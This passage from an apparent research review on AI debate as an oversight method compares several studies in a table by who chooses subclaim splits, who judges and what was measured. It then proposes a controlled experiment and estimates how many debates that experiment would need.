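Elasky and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the judge could ask questions between rounds, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is the closest any of these studies came to measuring what the judge gains by steering a debate, but asking about a finished solution gives a judge much less control than choosing the subclaims.

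### The missing comparison

We found no experiments that change only who chooses the split, though one may exist. The studies above differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't show whether that choice matters.

| Study | Who chose the split | Did the debate move down a tree? | Who judged | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | The proposer, who also chose the path | Yes, a shallow one | A stronger AI model | The opponent's estimates and the proposer's rewards |
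| Michael and colleagues | Nobody, though judges could ask questions | No | People who hadn't read the story | Judges' accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | Nobody | No | People and AI models | Accuracy before and after debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nobody, though the critic chose what to attack | No | A weaker AI model | The solver's accuracy and the judge's reliability |
| Arcadia Alignment | Nobody, though the critic chose what to attack | No | Weaker AI models | Accuracy of the solutions that the judge favoured |
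| Elasky and colleagues | Nobody, though the critic chose what to attack | No | Weaker AI models | Accuracy of the judge's verdicts |

Guan and Hou describe a second version of their debate in which the opponent picks the next subclaim, with the same limits on the tree's width and depth, but they report no results for it. The proposer chooses the split in both versions, so comparing them would test only who picks the path. They also suggest limiting the proposer to a few types of subclaim, such as a quotation or a statement that one claim follows from another, and comparing these debates with ones that have no such limit. That would test the effect of partly fixing the split in advance.

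A full comparison would extend the test suggested earlier for a proposer's advantage to all three arrangements. The proposer would choose the split in some debates, the judge would choose it in others, and a plan written beforehand would fix it in the rest. Everything else would stay the same. The opponent would pick the path in every debate, to keep the effect of who chooses the split separate from the effect of who chooses the path.

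Experiments should use claims that an opponent can know are false without knowing which step fails. Researchers could plant an error in a long proof and tell the opponent only that the conclusion is false. With short stories, an opponent can usually look up the error, so a proposer gains little from a clever split.

The researchers would also need to record whether each split was valid, whether the debate reached a false subclaim, and whether the judge recognised it. A failure at any of these points can lead to a wrong verdict on a false claim. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the splits, the opponent's estimates and the judge's answers were all unreliable, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards alone which problem to fix.

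Such an experiment would have to be large. If judges are right about 80% of the time, a standard test needs about 250 debates per arrangement to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 1,000 to detect a difference of 5. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 154 human debates. AI judges could decide thousands of debates much faster, but they may not respond to debate as people do. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people and GPT-5.2 more accurate but appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.
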